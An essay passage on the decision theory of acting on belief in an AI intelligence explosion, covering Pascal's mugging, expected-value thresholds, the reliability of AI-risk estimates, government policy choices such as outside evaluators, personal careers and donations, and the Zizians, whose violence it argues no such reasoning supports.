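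The same numbers show why Alexander's advice suits most people. Suppose someone finds twenty exciting ideas, each with a 5 per cent chance of being true, and acts on them all. On average one will be true, so they can expect to gain 100 from it and lose 190 on the other nineteen. They would do better to ignore all twenty. But someone who could tell which one was true would gain 100, so it helps to be good at judging ideas before starting to act on them.

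Finding out more before acting can also be worthwhile. At a probability of 5 per cent, a perfectly reliable test would be worth up to 5 units, because the person would then act only in the one case in twenty where action is justified. Research into how AI systems behave can therefore be worth doing even for someone who thinks an explosion improbable, provided the answer comes in time to be used.

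The gain of 100 has to be the difference that one's own action makes, not the value of saving humanity, because one extra researcher or donation will rarely decide whether humanity survives.

### When the stakes are enormous

The threshold falls as the possible gain rises. If acting gains a million instead of 100 and still loses only 10, it is worthwhile at any probability above about 1 in 100,000. Some believers expect a good singularity to bring happy lives to trillions of people, so it might seem that they should act no matter how improbable it is.

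Yudkowsky himself showed where this reasoning can lead. In his thought experiment *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people if you refuse. The arrows are a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one fewer arrow than the mugger's number, is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes.

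Some mathematical versions of Occam's razor base the probability of a claim on how much information it takes to state. Adding another arrow to the number of victims takes very little information, so the number grows far faster than the probability of the threat falls. A person who multiplies the two has to pay, even though they will naturally think the stranger is lying, and has to pay the next stranger as well. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

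*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a conversation between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who values two happy days exactly twice as much as one. The mugger has no weapon and promises Pascal extra happy days in return for his wallet. Suppose Pascal would give up his wallet for one happy day and thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger is honest. A promise of ten quadrillion days is then worth ten days to him, so he should hand over the wallet. Pascal could refuse if extra happy days became less valuable to him as they added up, or if he treated very small probabilities as zero.

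Such refusals also have problems. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) compares a donation that would certainly save one life with a donation to research that could create an immense number of happy lives but has only 1 chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of succeeding. By expected value, the research is better if the number of lives is large enough. Wilkinson finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but he defends it because he thinks every theory that avoids it has even stranger consequences.

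Belief in a singularity is a case of Pascal's mugging only if the singularity's probability is tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the boundary no higher than one in a million, because people already take precautions against risks about that small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet every airline pilot practises for it, and nobody considers that irrational. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people who worry about AI cite probabilities from 10 to 99 per cent, although the essay expresses doubt that extinction within ten years is nearly that likely.

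The numbers that believers cite don't settle the matter, since they could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A commenter on the Forum post suggested that small probabilities are suspicious more because they are weakly supported than because they are small. A one-in-a-trillion estimate based on years of tracking asteroids should be taken at face value, while a made-up number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The post's author agreed that weak support matters but preferred to account for it in the estimate. Someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish should lower the probability, perhaps drastically, and then act on the result.

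Yudkowsky also refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes. He argues that if one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding the world's fate, some other danger will have a larger chance, and people should work on that. He makes an exception for small contributions to a large project. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, each extra dollar changes that chance very slightly, but the project's chance of success is not tiny.

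### When acting might do harm

Szilard was right about the bomb, but whether his alarm did good is still unclear. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The letter helped start the American bomb programme. Germany never came close to a bomb, and in 1945 Szilard organized a petition against using the American one without first giving Japan a chance to surrender.

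The calculation above assumes that acting helps if the belief is true. Suppose instead that, if the belief is true, acting has a 75 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 25 per cent chance of losing 100. The expected gain in that case is 50, and acting is worthwhile only if the belief is more than 17 per cent probable. If the chance of helping falls to 55 per cent, the belief has to be at least 50 per cent probable. If the action is as likely to harm as to help, it is not worthwhile however probable the belief is.

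Larger stakes don't solve the problem of not knowing whether an action will help or harm. If the belief is true, and an action has a 49 per cent chance of gaining a million and a 51 per cent chance of losing a million, the expected result is a loss of 20,000. The claim that humanity's future depends on AI is therefore a reason to choose actions carefully, but it doesn't by itself justify any particular one.

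Acting on the belief can do harm. Safety researchers may discover techniques that make AI systems more capable, and according to Altman, Yudkowsky's warnings sped up the work they were meant to stop. The belief can also help to fulfil itself, so acting on it can change p as well as the gains and losses.

### Rules for governments

Governments have to decide for people who disagree about the probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that officials should give these estimates no weight. Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past cases or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Neither exists for human extinction by AI, so in their view the published probabilities are feelings expressed as numbers. A forecaster's record on elections or wars is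 also weak evidence of skill at predicting an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject.

They still recommend that governments adopt policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. A similar common rule is to take only steps that are good under several possible futures. An example with invented numbers shows how these rules differ from maximising expected value. Suppose halting the training of the most powerful models gains 100 if an intelligence explosion is coming and loses 10 if it isn't. Outside inspection of AI companies gains 20 if an explosion is coming and 1 if it isn't, because inspectors also find ordinary faults.

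| Probability of an explosion | Expected result of a halt | Expected result of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −8.9 | 1.2 |
| 5% | −4.5 | 2.0 |
| 12% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 28% | 20.8 | 6.3 |

Officials who maximise expected value will choose inspection if the probability is at most about 12 per cent and a halt if it is higher. Officials who want a step that is good in both futures, or who follow Narayanan and Kapoor, will choose inspection in every row. They never have to agree on a probability, which is a great practical advantage, but if the true figure is 28 per cent, they give up more than two-thirds of the benefit.

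Officials who refuse to use a probability still act as if they had one. A government that rejects a halt acts as if it thought an explosion less than 12 per cent likely. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed testing any rule by asking whether it would doom the planet if a great danger turned out to be real. This test raises a further problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI could cause extinction without clear warning, a government that waited for past cases or a tested theory would wait too long.

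The test is one-sided, however. A rule that let any sufficiently frightening forecast override people's freedom would pass it easily, yet would do great damage whenever the forecast was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the published estimates are too unreliable to justify drastic measures by themselves, though, as their critics rightly say, this doesn't mean the risk is zero. Officials could take steps that are worthwhile whether or not the forecasts are right, and say in advance what evidence, such as AI systems speeding up their own improvement, would lead them to do more.

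### Careers and donations

Private people can take risks that governments shouldn't, because they mostly suffer the consequences of their own mistakes themselves. Muehlhauser gave up a job that he could probably have replaced. If he was wrong, he lost some years but learned about the subject. Changing careers is therefore easier to defend than an irreversible action, such as spending one's retirement savings in the belief that money will soon be useless. Someone who expects a singularity in 2045 loses little by continuing to save, and will have the money if it doesn't happen. Saving also guards against the fatalism that Hughes associates with millenarian beliefs.

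Donors need to judge whether their money helps. In 2015, the organizer of a LessWrong reading group announced in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* that he was quitting the site. He thought there was too much uncertainty to tell how large the risk from AI was, or whether donations to MIRI reduced it at all. He wanted AI researchers to identify what they didn't know and run experiments, as scientists had done with asteroids. Those scientists built telescopes to find the orbits, sent probes to learn what asteroids are made of, and fired projectiles at high speed to study impacts.

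This is good advice where experiments are possible, and researchers can now run many that were impossible in 2015. But as one reply noted, nobody can compare universes with and without MIRI to see which turn out better. The organizer gave all his donations to Aubrey de Grey's foundation for research on ageing. It is also uncertain whether that research will lengthen anyone's life, so he seems to have applied his standard more strictly to one cause than the other.

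Giving everything to one cause can make sense, though. Suppose that 70 per cent of the cards in a shuffled pack are red and a player earns a point for each colour guessed correctly. A player who always guesses red will be right 70 per cent of the time, while one who guesses red for 70 per cent of the cards and black for the rest will be right only 58 per cent of the time. A small donor who wants to do the most expected good should likewise give only to the best cause, because their money is too little to change which cause is best. The argument doesn't extend to a person's own savings, because losing them all would hurt more than doubling them would help.

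### Building AI and slowing it down

Founders who fear AI often argue that someone will build it anyway, so it should be someone careful. If a dangerous AI is coming, a careful company might make the outcome safer, but by joining the race it also gives its competitors a reason to hurry. It is hard to know which effect is larger, and founders have a financial interest in believing it is the first. Maximising expected value supports founding such a company only if they have good evidence that the safety benefit is larger, and their belief that AI will be immensely powerful is not evidence of that.

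Many of the same people now want to slow down. In September 2026, two months after the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that Anthropic had committed on its own only to the outside evaluators, and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match that commitment.

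Inviting evaluators is the easiest of the three steps to justify. Evaluators would be useful even if no intelligence explosion is coming, so Narayanan and Kapoor's rule allows them, and a company can invite them without waiting for its rivals. Slowing down does more harm if the fear is mistaken, and a company that does it alone may give up its place to a less careful rival. That is a respectable reason to make the other two steps depend on what others do, but it also lets a company warn about the race while staying in it. Outsiders could test the company's sincerity by seeing whether it accepts a binding agreement when its rivals offer one.

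### The Zizians

The most disturbing conduct that people have connected with these ideas is the violence linked to the Zizians, a small group named after a blogger who wrote as Ziz. Several members had been involved in the rationalist community around LessWrong, and they held strong views about animal suffering and decision theory as well as AI. In 2025, prosecutors charged one person linked to the group with murdering a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont and another with murdering a landlord in California, though the charges alone do not establish what happened.

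Even if every charge is true, the case is weak evidence that belief in a singularity makes people violent. Many thousands of people have read the same essays and harmed nobody. Prosecutors in California alleged that the killer wanted to stop the landlord from testifying about an earlier attack, a motive unrelated to AI. The case fits Goetz's warning better, because the people involved took pride in following arguments further than others would.

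None of the rules discussed here supports killing someone to influence the future of AI. The harm is certain and permanent, the benefit depends on a long chain of guesses, and violence could easily discredit the cause. Someone good at arguing might still construct a calculation in which the stakes outweigh all this. Goetz suggested that someone who reaches a repulsive conclusion should suspect that their reasoning has removed a safeguard. Revulsion is generally an unreliable guide, because people have felt it towards harmless things. But the calculation is almost certainly wrong, and if it is, someone whose revulsion stops them from killing loses very little.
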